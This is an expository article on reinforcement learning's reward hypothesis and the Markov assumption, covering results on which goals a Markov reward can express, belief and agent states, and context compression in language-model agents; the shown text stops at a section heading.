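# When every task can be written as reward maximisation: the reward hypothesis and its Markov assumption

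## The reward hypothesis and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a system can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much as possible of a numerical signal, called the reward. The computer scientist Richard Sutton put forward the reward hypothesis in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of ...". A scalar is a single number. If the hypothesis is true, wanting to win at chess and wanting to bring up happy children can both be described as wanting some running total of numbers to be as high as possible on average.

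Sutton posted the sentence on a web page at the University of Alberta. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, later discussed it in a guest lecture for an online course. According to one student's notes (Bochman, 2022, *Markov Decision Processes*), Littman introduced it by adapting a proverb: giving a man a fish is traditional programming, teaching him to fish is supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), and giving him a need for fish and letting him figure it out is reinforcement learning. The sentence also appears in the textbook Sutton wrote with Andrew Barto. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) cites the book's 2018 edition alongside the original web page and Littman's lecture. Some papers credit Sutton and Littman jointly, including *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2021). The wording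 has hardly changed in twenty years of teaching, and a University of Edinburgh lecture, *Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Herrmann, 2025), presents it as Sutton wrote it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of the three dogmas.

### Agents, rewards and returns

The agent is the learner and decision-maker. At each step it receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment responds. An environment consists of states (the situations that can arise), the actions available to the agent, and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action for each state, or for each history, which is the full sequence of observations and actions so far. A policy may involve chance, as in "search with probability 0.7, otherwise wait".

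None of this yet contains a goal. The goal comes in with a reward function, which attaches a number to each step, and with a discount, a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards relative to earlier ones. An environment together with a reward function and a discount is a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of the field. (The word "Markov" signals that the current state already contains everything in the past that bears on what comes next.)

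Suppose a robot collects empty cans, earns one point per can, and must stop after three steps. Under a policy called Near, it picks up one can at each step in a nearby room, so its rewards are 1, 1, 1. Under a policy called Far, it spends two steps reaching a more distant room and picks up every can there on the third. That room holds three cans half of the time and four the other half, so the rewards are either 0, 0, 3 or 0, 0, 4.

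The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run. With a discount γ it is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a run of Near has the return 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A run of Far has the return 0.81 × 3 = 2.43 if the robot is unlucky and 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 if it is lucky. The value of a policy is its expected return, which is the average of its possible returns weighted by their probabilities. This is 2.71 for Near and (2.43 + 3.24) / 2 = 2.835 for Far. An agent that maximises expected return therefore goes to the far room, even though half of its trips there turn out worse than staying near. An owner who dislikes gambling may not want that, at least if the points measure what the owner cares about. Littman raises this worry, and Bochman lists risk aversion among his challenges to the hypothesis.

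With a lower discount of 0.8, Near is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 and Far is worth 0.64 × 3.5 = 2.24, so the robot should stay where it is. The better choice changes at a discount of about 0.86. The cans and the points are the same as before, so choosing a discount is partly choosing a goal. Asking whether a goal "has a reward" is therefore asking about a reward function and a discount together.

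### What the sentence has to mean

Sutton's sentence is informal, so nobody can prove or refute it without first defining several of its phrases. Different definitions give different hypotheses.

Abel and colleagues define "goals and purposes" in terms of behaviour. In a given environment, a goal is a ranking of policies or a list of the policies that count as good. Bowling and colleagues instead define a goal as a preference about what happens. Formally, it is a preference relation over histories or, since chance plays a part, over probability distributions over histories. Their definition makes no reference to any environment. The robot's owner can prefer four cans to three without knowing where the rooms are. The environment then determines which histories are possible, and the agent has to find a policy that brings about a good one.

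Bowling and colleagues object that the behavioural definition leaves too small a role for intelligence. If the goal is itself a policy, an agent can achieve it by executing that policy, and the hard thinking was done beforehand. The objection seems right for a theory of intelligence, but it matters less for the question of what a designer can ask for, because people do state goals as rules of conduct, such as never entering the laboratory without knocking. Even so, the definition by histories loses few such goals. Histories contain actions as well as observations, so the rule about knocking can be expressed as a preference for histories in which the robot knocks.

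The phrase "cumulative sum" looks like plain arithmetic, but researchers in reinforcement learning add up rewards in more than one way. For a game of chess, which ends, they can take the total. For a task with no end they usually discount, or else they compare the average reward per step. Sutton's sentence does not mention a discount at all. Bowling and colleagues cover these cases with one formula, using a device that they take from work by White in 2017: the discount may vary with the transition, that is, with the observation and action of the step. Each reward is then multiplied by the discounts of all the steps before it, so that the sum becomes

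r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃ + …

If the first step has a discount of 0.9 and the second a discount of 0.5, the third reward is multiplied by 0.45. A discount of 1 at every step gives the plain total, and a constant discount below 1 gives the sum from the can example. A discount of 0 at the end of an episode excludes all later rewards, so the result of one game of chess doesn't count towards the total for the game before it. This is a generous reading of the hypothesis, because each extra kind of sum is another chance to match a goal. A critic who insisted on a single constant discount would be attacking a version that is easier to refute.

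A chess program can tell from the board that it has won, so it can compute its own reward. A tidying robot may be unable to tell whether its owner is pleased, in which case someone else must supply the reward. Bowling and colleagues call a goal subjective when the agent can compute the reward from its own observations, and objective when an outside observer provides it. They develop their result for subjective goals and then extend it to a designer who has her own observations. In both settings, the reward must depend only on the latest experience. The hypothesis would be much easier to satisfy if the reward could depend on the whole history, so much of its difficulty comes from the word "received".

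The remaining term, "well thought of", is vague. Bowling and colleagues take it strictly to mean that for any goal there must be a reward function and a discount under which policies rank the same by value as they do by the goal. Suppose the owner of the can robot ranks Far above Near and Near above standing still. A reward of one point for arriving in the far room, with nothing for cans, makes Far the best policy but ties Near with standing still at zero. This reward fails to express the owner's goal on the strict reading, though it succeeds on a looser one that requires only that the best policies come out best. The looser reading could be enough for a designer who cares only about what a perfectly trained robot does. She would have reason to want the strict one if she expected training to stop short of the optimum, as it generally does outside toy problems, because the rest of the ranking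 then determines which imperfect robot she gets.

On either reading the hypothesis says "all", and a single goal with no matching reward is enough to refute it.

### Existence, design and intelligence

On this reading, the reward hypothesis is the claim that for every goal there exists a reward whose maximisation amounts to pursuing that goal. It does not imply that designers can find the right reward, or that maximising reward is all there is to intelligence, though people often argue about it as if it did.

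Finding a reward is hard even for simple tasks. Littman's example, as Bochman recounts it, is the air conditioning in a car. The fuel it uses can be measured, but the passengers' comfort is much harder to quantify, especially when they disagree about the temperature. Littman's lecture also compares two ways of rewarding an agent for reaching a target, such as the exit of a maze. The first gives +1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else. Without a discount, an agent that gets out after ten steps then has the same return as one that gets out after ten thousand, so neither has a reason to hurry. The second gives a reward of -1 for every step spent inside, which encourages the agent to leave quickly but fails if it might get stuck forever. Any chance of getting stuck makes the expected return minus infinity, so a policy that gets stuck once in a million runs scores no better than one that gets stuck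 every other run. A discount of 0.9 helps in both cases, because the reward at the exit shrinks with delay and staying in the maze forever adds up to a total penalty of at most 10 points.

A reward doesn't have to be specified by a programmer. Littman's list of sources includes human feedback and inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. All these methods can go wrong. Bochman warns that a chess program with an added reward for controlling the centre of the board might focus on the centre and neglect the rest of the game. Such a failure is not evidence against the reward hypothesis, because a suitable reward for winning at chess exists (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss) and the designer in the example chose a different one.

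In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), including Sutton, propose that maximising reward is enough to drive behaviour that shows most, if not all, of the abilities studied in natural and artificial intelligence. They argue against the view that each ability needs its own goal or goals, such as recognising objects for perception or parsing sentences for language. Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis asserts that a reward exists for any given goal, whereas *Reward is enough* asserts that pursuing a reward will produce abilities nobody specified.

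One can consistently accept either claim and reject the other. Every goal might have a reward even if no agent that merely maximises reward will ever learn to talk. Reward might also have produced language and social life even if some human purposes cannot be written as a sum of rewards. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, argues that reward maximisation cannot explain many activities, including perception, language and imitation. Even if he is right about all of them, it does not follow that some goal lacks a reward, and Sutton's sentence concerns only whether every goal has one.

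The existence claim has large consequences when combined with a definition of intelligence. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, defined intelligence in 1998 as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If he is right, and if pursuing any goal amounts to maximising some reward, then a full solution to reinforcement learning would be sufficient for building AI. Bowling and colleagues draw this conclusion and add, more tentatively, that such a solution might also be necessary, since a system able to achieve every goal would have to maximise expected cumulative reward at least implicitly. Sutton had expressed a related hope in 1992, in a remark quoted by Abel and Herrmann about the appeal of reinforcement learning as "in a sense the whole AI problem in a microcosm". The inference is valid, but "solving reinforcement learning" has to mean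 building a learner that succeeds with any reward in any environment, and someone would still have to write down the reward for the goal they had in mind. The inference also depends on every goal having a corresponding reward. If some goals have none, a perfect reward maximiser might be unable to pursue them, and so would lack part of what McCarthy defined as intelligence.

There are two main formal answers to whether the existence claim is true. Abel and colleagues ask whether a designer can convey a task to a learning agent by a Markov reward, which is computed from the latest state and action alone. They show that for some tasks no such reward exists. Bowling and colleagues ask what conditions a preference over histories must meet for a Markov reward to represent it. They find five that are jointly necessary and sufficient, four of them standard in the theory of rational choice and the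 fifth new. They conclude that the hypothesis holds for exactly the goals that meet these conditions.

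## What a state must contain

Sutton's sentence does not mention a state. Researchers introduce one when they formalise the sentence by writing the reward as a function R(s, a) of a state s and an action a. Most of the literature assumes that the reward can be written this way, according to *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2025). Engineers use this assumption too. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to score camera images of a robot arm at work. The network scores only the current scene, as hand-written reward functions typically do.

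Murphy thinks the reward will generally have to depend on more than the latest step. His example is the video game Minecraft, where it can be hard to tell from a single moment whether a player has carried out an instruction such as shearing a sheep. The reward model he describes, MineCLIP, therefore scores a sequence of recent frames. Whether a goal has a Markov reward can depend on what the designer includes in the state, so "state" needs a definition.

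### The Markov property

Let h be a history and f(h) some summary of it, such as the latest observation, the last four observations or a running total. The summary is a Markov state if, for every history h and every action a,

P(next observation, next reward | f(h), a) = P(next observation, next reward | h, a).

Someone who has only the summary can then forecast the next step as well as someone who has the complete record.

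The definition needs a further condition, because a summary that predicts the next observation may not predict later ones. A summary recomputed from the full record at each step could omit a fact until just before it affected the next observation. It would satisfy the definition at every step and still be useless for planning. The further condition is that each new summary can be computed from the previous summary, the action and what the environment returns. One-step forecasts can then be chained into forecasts of any length. Csaba Szepesvári (2023), in lecture notes also titled *Markov Decision Processes*, solves the problem differently, by requiring each state to predict the next reward and the next state, rather than the next observation.

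Szepesvári adds that the property must hold however the agent behaves, so long as it chooses its actions from past information. Suppose a vending machine needs two coins and its front always looks the same. If the agent never inserts a coin, the machine's appearance is enough to predict what happens next, since nothing ever happens. Once the agent starts inserting coins, the appearance is no longer enough. Under Szepesvári's test, the property fails if two histories end in the same observation and action but the probabilities of what follows differ. Inserting a first coin and inserting a second give such a pair, because the machine looks the same both times but only the second coin releases a drink.

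He also complains that researchers often call observations "states" even when the observations fail this test. The distinction matters here because a claim that some goal "cannot be a function of the state" means little if the "state" was only an observation.

### Four properties that share a phrase

People use "depends only on the current state" for at least four different things.

| Property | What it describes | What it requires |
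|---|---|---|
| Markov transitions | the environment | The current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state |
| Markov reward | the reward function | The current state and action fix the reward |
| State-only policy | the agent | The agent picks its action from the current state alone |
| Preferences that ignore the past | the goal | The ranking of possible futures is the same whatever came before |

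Markov transitions do not imply a Markov reward. Suppose a robot works in a kitchen and an office. At each step it can stay where it is or walk to the other room, and every walk from the kitchen to the office delivers a cup of coffee. The robot's position and action settle where it will be next, so its position is Markov as far as the transitions go. But the owner wants only one coffee, and she gives the robot 1 point for its first delivery and nothing for any later one. Compare two histories that both end with the robot in the kitchen, about to walk to the office. If it has not yet delivered a coffee, the walk earns 1 point. If it has, the walk earns 0. The position and the action are the same in both cases, so no function of the two can give the right reward. (A single remembered fact, whether a delivery has taken place, would be enough to repair it.)

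The failure can affect behaviour too. Suppose the robot starts in the office, loses 0.1 points for each walk, and has a discount of 0.9. The best plan is to fetch one coffee and then stay put. This returns 0.9 for the delivery on the second step, minus 0.1 and 0.09 for the two walks, for a total of 0.71. A robot that reads only its position cannot follow this plan, because it needs to leave the office at the start and remain there later. If it always stays in the office, it scores 0. If it walks at every step, it keeps losing points for ever and scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. If it leaves the office with a probability of about one in six, and always returns from the kitchen at once, its expected return rises to about 0.32. That is still less than half of the 0.71 it could get by remembering whether it had already delivered a coffee.

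A reward that depends on the past does not always cause such trouble. Suppose a can-collecting robot sees a green or a red light when it is switched on, and earns one point per can after green and two after red. If the state is only the robot's position, the reward is not Markov, because it also depends on the light. But doubling every reward does not change the ranking of futures, so the preferences from any position are the same after either light, and a policy that uses only the position can be optimal.

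The converse mistake is to infer that preferences are Markov because the transitions are. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) gives a small example in which an agent reaches a middle state by one of two routes and then chooses between two ways onward. Although the transitions are Markov, the agent may favour one way onward after the first route and the other after the second, so it has to remember its route to choose. A hill-walker who likes to come down by the path she did not take up has preferences of this kind. At the summit, she has to remember which path she took up to know which one she wants to take down, even though her route up does not affect where each path leads.

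Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh think it reasonable to assume that a state containing everything relevant to predicting the future also contains everything needed to compare futures. They still make this a separate axiom, called memorylessness, and they are right to do so, since the hill-walker shows no sign of irrationality. One could reply that her real state was "at the summit, having come up by the north path" all along, but the same reply could be made for almost any goal, and it changes the state to suit the goal.

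### A signal at the start of a corridor

The coffee robot lacks a record of something it did. An agent may also lack a fact about the world that it saw once and can no longer see. Suppose an agent enters a corridor and sees a signal, which is "left" or "right" with equal probability. It then walks to a junction that looks the same whichever signal appeared. It earns 1 point for turning in the signalled direction and 0 for turning the other way.

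Let the agent read only what is in front of it, and let it turn left at the junction with probability p. It is correct with probability p when the signal said left and with probability 1 − p when the signal said right. On average it is correct with probability

½p + ½(1 − p) = ½.

The p cancels, so training cannot improve on guessing. An agent that stores one bit, 0 for left and 1 for right, can turn the correct way every time. Adding this bit to the observation makes it a Markov state.

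An agent can have room for the bit and still fail to learn to use it. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports an experiment in which several kinds of neural network were trained on a gridworld of this type. An object near the start indicated the correct turn, but the agent could see only a 3 × 3 patch of squares, so it had to find the object first. Three types of network with memory (GRU, LSTM and RetNet) averaged 49 to 50 per cent success, no better than chance. When the researchers added one version of a bonus for visiting unfamiliar surroundings, these networks' success rates rose by 42 to 48 percentage points.

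The networks' memory had therefore been large enough from the start, but they had lacked enough experience of the object to connect it with the reward. Proving that a compact Markov state exists does not show how hard it will be for a learner to find it.

### Why the assumption is wanted

If an MDP has finitely many states and actions, a Markov reward and a constant discount γ below 1, then at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. The proof uses an idea from the mathematician Richard Bellman.

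Take two histories that end in the same state s. Whatever plan the agent could follow after one of them, it could also follow after the other, by acting as if the other history had happened. The rewards from then on would have the same distribution, because transitions and rewards depend only on states and actions. So the best expected return obtainable from that point is a single number V(s), however the agent got there. Since the return is the next reward plus γ times the return that follows, this number satisfies Bellman's equation:

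V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′.

Choosing one action that attains the maximum in each state gives a policy that depends only on the current state. If an agent follows this policy for n steps and then obtains the best expected return possible from the state it has reached, its total expected return is exactly V(s), by Bellman's equation applied n times. An agent that keeps following the policy can fall short of this only after step n, and the factor γⁿ shrinks that shortfall towards zero as n grows. The policy's value is therefore V(s). Since V(s) is the best that any policy can achieve, including policies that use the entire history, the agent cannot improve its expected return by using past states and actions as well.

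We can do this calculation for the coffee robot once its state records both its position and whether it has delivered the coffee. After the delivery, the best value is 0, which the robot gets by staying put. Before the delivery, the value in the kitchen is −0.1 + 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.9, and the value in the office is −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.71, the same as before.

The result makes the search for a good policy much smaller. With ten states and four actions, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, policies that assign one action to each state. The result also makes it possible to learn from single steps. In temporal-difference learning, which Murphy describes, the learner moves its estimate of V(s) a little towards r + γV(s′) each time it passes from s to s′ with reward r. Every visit to s updates the same estimate, whatever happened before the visit. If s is not a Markov state, the learner averages over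 situations that may require different actions. In the corridor, for example, it would find that both turns are worth one half.

The theorem is stated for discounted tasks and needs a qualification for tasks with a fixed end. *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making* (2026) gives the standard one, which is that a policy can still depend only on the current state but may need a different rule at each time step. A can-collecting robot with three steps left may do well to set out for a distant room, but in the same place with one step left, it should pick up whatever is nearby. For a single fixed rule to be optimal, the time remaining has to be part of the state.

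### Cheap to satisfy, costly to use

Every task has a Markov state, because the two sides of the definition are identical when the summary is the whole history, f(h) = h. Murphy notes in a footnote that assuming a Markovian environment loses no generality, since one can always expand the state to include the past.

Using the whole history as the state makes the number of states very large. With 10 possible observations and 4 possible actions, each step adds one of 40 action–observation pairs, so there are 40²⁰ histories of 20 steps, or about 10³². A program that went through a billion of them per second would need about three million billion years. Because a history grows at every step, no history occurs twice within a run, so a learner that kept a separate estimate for each one would almost never get to use what it had learned.

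The theorem about optimal policies also becomes trivial. It shows that an agent can act optimally using only the current state, but if the state is the full history, this just means that the agent can act optimally using all the information it has. It is therefore more useful to ask how small a task's Markov state can be. For the corridor, the current observation and one bit are enough, however long the corridor is.

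### Belief states and agent states

When the agent cannot see the environment's true state, the standard model is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. The environment has a hidden state with Markov transitions, and the agent receives observations that depend on that state and may contain errors. The classical summary of the past is the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything the agent has seen and done.

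A belief can compress a long history. Suppose the signal in the corridor is correct only 80 per cent of the time, and the agent can look at it repeatedly, with each look independent of the others. After one "left", the odds that left is correct are 4 to 1. After two, they are 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. A "left" followed by a "right" brings the odds back to even. The belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of "left" and "right" signals, so the 1,024 possible sequences of ten looks lead to 11 different beliefs. The agent can update its belief by Bayes' rule after each look and discard the sequence.

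A belief state is enough for optimal action in a POMDP, but Murphy calls computing it and the best policy based on it "wildly intractable" in general, so many approximations exist. *ABBEL* (2025) applies belief states to language models, using the word game Wordle as an example. The hidden state is a secret five-letter word and the number of guesses so far. At each step, the model first writes an updated description of the belief state, then chooses its guess using this description instead of the record of the game. The description is much easier to produce than an exact probability for every word, but it may be wrong.

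A belief state deals only with uncertainty about the hidden state, so it does not solve every problem of memory. The coffee robot knows its position exactly but still cannot tell whether the next delivery will earn a point. Belief states suffice only when the reward is Markov in the hidden state. Malegaonkar and colleagues also allow for rewards that are not, by letting the reward in their POMDPs depend on the full history.

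Another approach defines states by predictions instead of hidden states. Two histories can share a state if they lead to the same predictions about future observations under every course of action. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) adopts this view for text environments. Its state only has to keep the distinctions that affect what the agent will observe later, and does not have to recover the environment's hidden state.

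In practice, most agents use a summary that nobody has shown to be Markov. This summary, called the agent state, is whatever the agent carries from one step to the next and updates from its latest action and observation. A common choice is the last few observations. Four consecutive images of a ball game show which way the ball is moving, which one image cannot. But by the end of a corridor a dozen steps long, the last four images no longer include the signal. A recurrent neural network, which feeds part of its own output back in at the next step, has no fixed cut-off, but the corridor experiment shows that it may still fail to retain what matters.

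Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, study learning with agent states from one continuing stream of experience, with few assumptions about what generates it. They describe their work as the first to extend regret analysis to this setting. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent collects and the reward a reference policy would have collected. It lets a designer assess how much the agent loses by relying on its state as a summary of experience, rather than whether that summary is Markov. This is less useful for judging the reward hypothesis, because a reward that almost expresses a goal still fails to express it, even though a nearly optimal policy may be good enough in practice.

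### Text as state

In the set-up described in *AgentOCR* (2026), a language model working as an agent gets an instruction and the history so far, writes an action such as a call to an external tool, and receives the tool's output as its next observation. If the model's input includes everything it has received and written, that text is the whole history and therefore a Markov state. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues, 2026) calls this full history "sufficient by construction".

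The environment's state can still include more than the text. Suppose the tool is a booking system that also holds other customers' reservations. Two identical conversations can then get different replies to the same request. The text still satisfies the definition of a Markov state, because the history allows no better forecast. But it is a mistake to treat the task as an ordinary MDP in which the text is everything there is to know, because the next reply depends on the contents of the booking system, and the text supports only a belief about them.

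Shortening the text can break the Markov property. Models can read only a limited amount at once, and long tasks exceed that limit. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the agent replaces its accumulated text with a summary or a selection. The agent then chooses its actions from the shortened text, but the environment's responses still depend on the full history, as the notation in *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) makes explicit.

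Suppose the agent saves a file and a later summary leaves it out. The file will still appear when the agent lists the folder, but nobody could predict this from the summary. If the agent's only tool were a calculator, leaving out earlier calls would do no such harm, because the answer to a sum does not depend on the sums before it. So the Markov property fails when the summary leaves out something that a later output or reward depends on, as happens in many cases with tools that keep files, settings or records.

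Even a small omission can make a state inadequate. Tool outputs mix prose and code with exact values such as file paths and identifiers. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the prose and code tolerate heavy compression, but changing one character of an exact value can invalidate a later action. In *Adapting Context Compression*, the average success rate fell as the compression window shrank, and the share of tasks solved in all three attempts fell faster than the share solved at least once. Agents with smaller windows also took more steps, possibly because they had to look things up again.

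The agent still does not have to keep everything. *FOCUS* (2026) argues that a compressed record should preserve the information needed for future decisions, but does not have to be complete enough to reconstruct every past event. The information needed cannot be measured directly, because the decisions have not been made yet.

Chittepu and colleagues get around this by testing how well the agent does with different summaries. Their summaries are short programs that update a record after each step, and they use a search guided by a language model to look for programs that keep the record small without lowering the success rate. In two simulated text environments, the best programs cut the average input by up to 71 per cent (ALFWorld) and 57 per cent (ScienceWorld). Success was 1.7 percentage points higher than with the full history, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.8 to +5.3,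 so the researchers detected no real difference.

These records pass a weaker test than the Markov property. Chittepu and colleagues require only that one fixed agent succeed about as often as before, a test they chose deliberately because an agent can often succeed in several ways. Passing this test doesn't ensure that the reward can be computed from the state. If the coffee robot starts in the kitchen and follows the rule "in the kitchen, walk; in the office, stay", it makes its one delivery and collects the largest return available. It needs to know only its position, so position alone passes the test. Yet the owner could not write her reward as a function of position and action, because that function would also have to give the correct reward for a second delivery, even though this robot never makes one.

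## Tasks that no Markov reward can express

The owner of the coffee robot had decided in advance what each delivery was worth, and no function of position and action could reproduce her numbers. If she only wanted a certain behaviour, though, she could have tried any other reward that produced it. Abel and colleagues study this easier problem. They start from a task described without numbers and ask whether at least one Markov reward can express it.

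### Alice and Bob

In the thought experiment, Alice, a designer, has a task in mind for Bob, a learning agent who maximises reward. She may think of the task as an instruction ("balance this pole") or as a state of affairs, such as any winning position in chess. Bob learns only from the rewards that Alice's reward function gives him as he acts, and never sees the task itself.

The story separates what a task is from how Alice communicates it. Researchers in reinforcement learning often identify a task with its reward function, and by that definition every task trivially has a reward. Abel and colleagues instead treat reward as a language for expressing tasks, so they can ask whether there are tasks it cannot express.

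Abel and colleagues make six assumptions. The environment is finite. The discount is part of the environment, so Alice can't choose it. Her reward function is Markov and deterministic, so the same step always earns the same reward. The policies she judges are also deterministic and choose an action from the current state alone. A reward counts as expressing the task if it gives the right values from the start state. They also ignore how the choice of reward affects how quickly Bob learns, although designers often add rewards to speed up learning.

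### Three ways to state a task

Suppose Bob is a household robot. There are two states, morning and evening, and every run starts in the morning. In each state he can walk the dog (action 1) or vacuum the floor (action 2), and either action leads to the other state. This gives four deterministic policies. Let π₁₂ be the policy of walking the dog in the morning and vacuuming in the evening, and label the others the same way.

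Alice can state her task as a set of acceptable policies, with every other policy counted as bad. "Do each job once a day, in either order" is the set {π₁₂, π₂₁}, and "Walk the dog at least once a day" is {π₁₁, π₁₂, π₂₁}.

Abel and colleagues define two ways for a reward to realise such a set. In the "equal" version, all the acceptable policies have the same value from the start state, and every other policy has a lower one. In the "range" version, the acceptable policies may differ in value, as long as each of them beats every bad policy. Any reward that meets the equal version also meets the range version. To see the difference, give Bob one point for each walk and nothing for vacuuming, with a discount of 0.9:

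| Policy | Morning | Evening | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | walk | walk | 10 |
| π₁₂ | walk | vacuum | 5.26 |
| π₂₁ | vacuum | walk | 4.74 |
| π₂₂ | vacuum | vacuum | 0 |

This reward realises "at least one walk a day" in the range version, since the three acceptable policies all score higher than π₂₂. It fails the equal version, because Bob will strongly prefer two walks to one while Alice is indifferent.

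A list of good policies does not rank the bad ones. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid, taken from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, that has a goal square and a square on fire. If the task is just to reach the goal as fast as possible, walking straight into the fire and standing still for ever both fail, and nothing in the task makes one worse than the other. Alice can rank such failures with a partial ordering of policies, in which she places some policies above others, declares some equal and may leave the rest uncompared. A reward realises the ordering if the policies' values from the start state agree with every comparison she made. A set of acceptable policies in the equal version is then an ordering with two levels.

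She can also state the task as a partial ordering of trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions from one run of a fixed length. A reward realises the ordering if the trajectories' discounted returns agree with it. This lets her specify how Bob should reach a goal as well as which goal to reach. For example, she could ask him to reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or else to reach a lesser goal within twenty.

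### A state that Bob never reaches

The first counterexample has two states and two actions. Bob starts in the left-hand state, and if he takes action 2 there, he never reaches the right-hand state. Alice accepts only the policy π₂₁, which takes action 2 on the left and action 1 on the right.

The policy π₂₂ also takes action 2 on the left and differs from π₂₁ only in its action on the right. Bob never reaches the right under either policy, so both produce the same sequence of states and actions, and any reward gives them the same value. Therefore, no reward can put π₂₁ strictly above π₂₂.

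People sometimes care about what someone would do in a situation that never arises. An employer may want a night guard who would call the fire brigade, even in a year without fires. But reward depends only on what happens, so it can't distinguish this guard from one who would run away. If some runs started in the right-hand state, the difference would show up in the rewards.

This is also the only way a task with a single acceptable policy can fail. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. One such reward gives Bob a point whenever he takes the action the policy prescribes and nothing otherwise. Any policy that departs from the acceptable one in a state it visits earns less, so the only policies that tie with it are those that differ from it only in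 states Bob never visits.

Later work mostly excludes such cases. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, calls a task consistent only if no acceptable policy matches an unacceptable one in how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Bowling and colleagues exclude them by assuming that policies that lead to the same histories rank equally. This seems reasonable, because Alice would see no difference in what Bob did.

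### One walk and one round of vacuuming

The second counterexample is harder to dismiss because it has the same structure as Alice's request that Bob do each job once a day, in either order. The acceptable policies are π₁₂ and π₂₁, so Alice would not accept Bob walking the dog twice and never vacuuming.

Let R(morning, i) and R(evening, j) be the rewards for doing job i in the morning and job j in the evening. A policy πᵢⱼ collects these two rewards alternately for ever, so its value from the start state is

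Vᵢⱼ = [R(morning, i) + γR(evening, j)] / (1 − γ²).

Now add the values of the two acceptable policies. The sum contains the reward for each job in the morning once and the reward for each job in the evening once. So does the sum for the two bad policies, with the same weights. Therefore

V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂.

If V₁₂ and V₂₁ were both greater than V₁₁ and V₂₂, the left-hand side of the equation would be greater than the right. So no Markov reward makes both acceptable policies better than both bad ones, even in the more lenient range version. A Markov reward also can't express the same task written as an ordering of policies. It can't express the corresponding ordering of two-step trajectories either, because their returns satisfy the same equation without the division by 1 − γ².

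The equation also shows that no reward realises the equal version of the task of walking the dog at least once a day. If π₁₁, π₁₂ and π₂₁ all have the same value, then π₂₂ must have that value too, so no reward can rank it below them.

The table above gives some intuition for the failure. With one point per walk, the acceptable policies for "each job once" score 5.26 and 4.74, between the bad ones at 10 and 0. Alice wants a moderate amount of dog-walking, but Bob maximises, so he chooses a policy at one end of the scale. Miura shows that Alice can express the task if she can impose limits on the score instead. His version of the example counts the uses of one action with a discount of 0.9 and accepts policies that score from 2 to 8, which are exactly the two she wants. He writes these limits as two reward functions, each with a minimum, so Bob no longer has a single reward to maximise.

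Abel and colleagues state that changing the discount, or what the actions do, would not make the task in this example expressible with a Markov reward. They give no detailed argument, but a step in another of their proofs supplies one.

Suppose that for some discount, transitions and reward, π₁₂ and π₂₁ both had higher values from the start state than π₁₁ and π₂₂. If π₁₂ were not optimal from every state, then by the policy-improvement theorem Bob could change its action in one state and do better from that state and no worse from any other. But changing one action of π₁₂ gives either π₁₁ or π₂₂, and both do worse from the start state. So π₁₂ must be optimal from every state, and by the same reasoning so must π₂₁. These two policies take different actions in each state, so both actions must be optimal in both states. Then π₁₁ and π₂₂ are optimal too, which contradicts the supposition.

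Alice can still get her chores done by picking one acceptable policy, say π₁₂, and rewarding only that one, but she can't convey that either order will do. This matters little in a house with two states, where she can easily find an acceptable policy. In a large environment, she may be able to recognise good behaviour without being able to produce it. Choosing one policy in advance then means doing much of the work she wanted Bob to do.

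### Moving in one direction

Abel and colleagues also give an example on a grid, where the state is Bob's position (x, y) and the task is to always move in the same direction. Four policies are acceptable, one each for left, right, up and down.

Suppose first that a run may start in any cell. If a reward makes all four policies optimal from every cell, then all four moves are optimal in every cell, and Bob does just as well by changing direction along the way. The range version fails too, by the argument about changing one action at a time. The task depends on which way Bob was going, which his position doesn't record.

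The example is weaker if every run starts in the same cell. On an open grid, Bob's position then shows his direction, because if he is to the left of the start he must have been moving left. Alice can give him a point for each step outwards along the starting row or column, and for continuing to push against the outer wall once he reaches it. Bob then does best by going straight. A Markov reward still can't express the task under the official definition, but only because some policies differ from "always left" in cells that Bob never visits, as in the first counterexample.

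A second grid task avoids this problem. In a blog post by Abel and colleagues, Bob starts in a corner and has to go all the way round a central obstacle, either clockwise or anticlockwise. Both routes pass through the same cells, so his direction can no longer be inferred from his position. If both routes are optimal from the start, a step in either direction is optimal in every cell along the way, and stepping back and forth between two cells is as good as completing the circuit. Whether a clockwise step is right depends on whether Bob was already going clockwise, and a Markov reward cannot depend on that history.

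### Some environments or all of them

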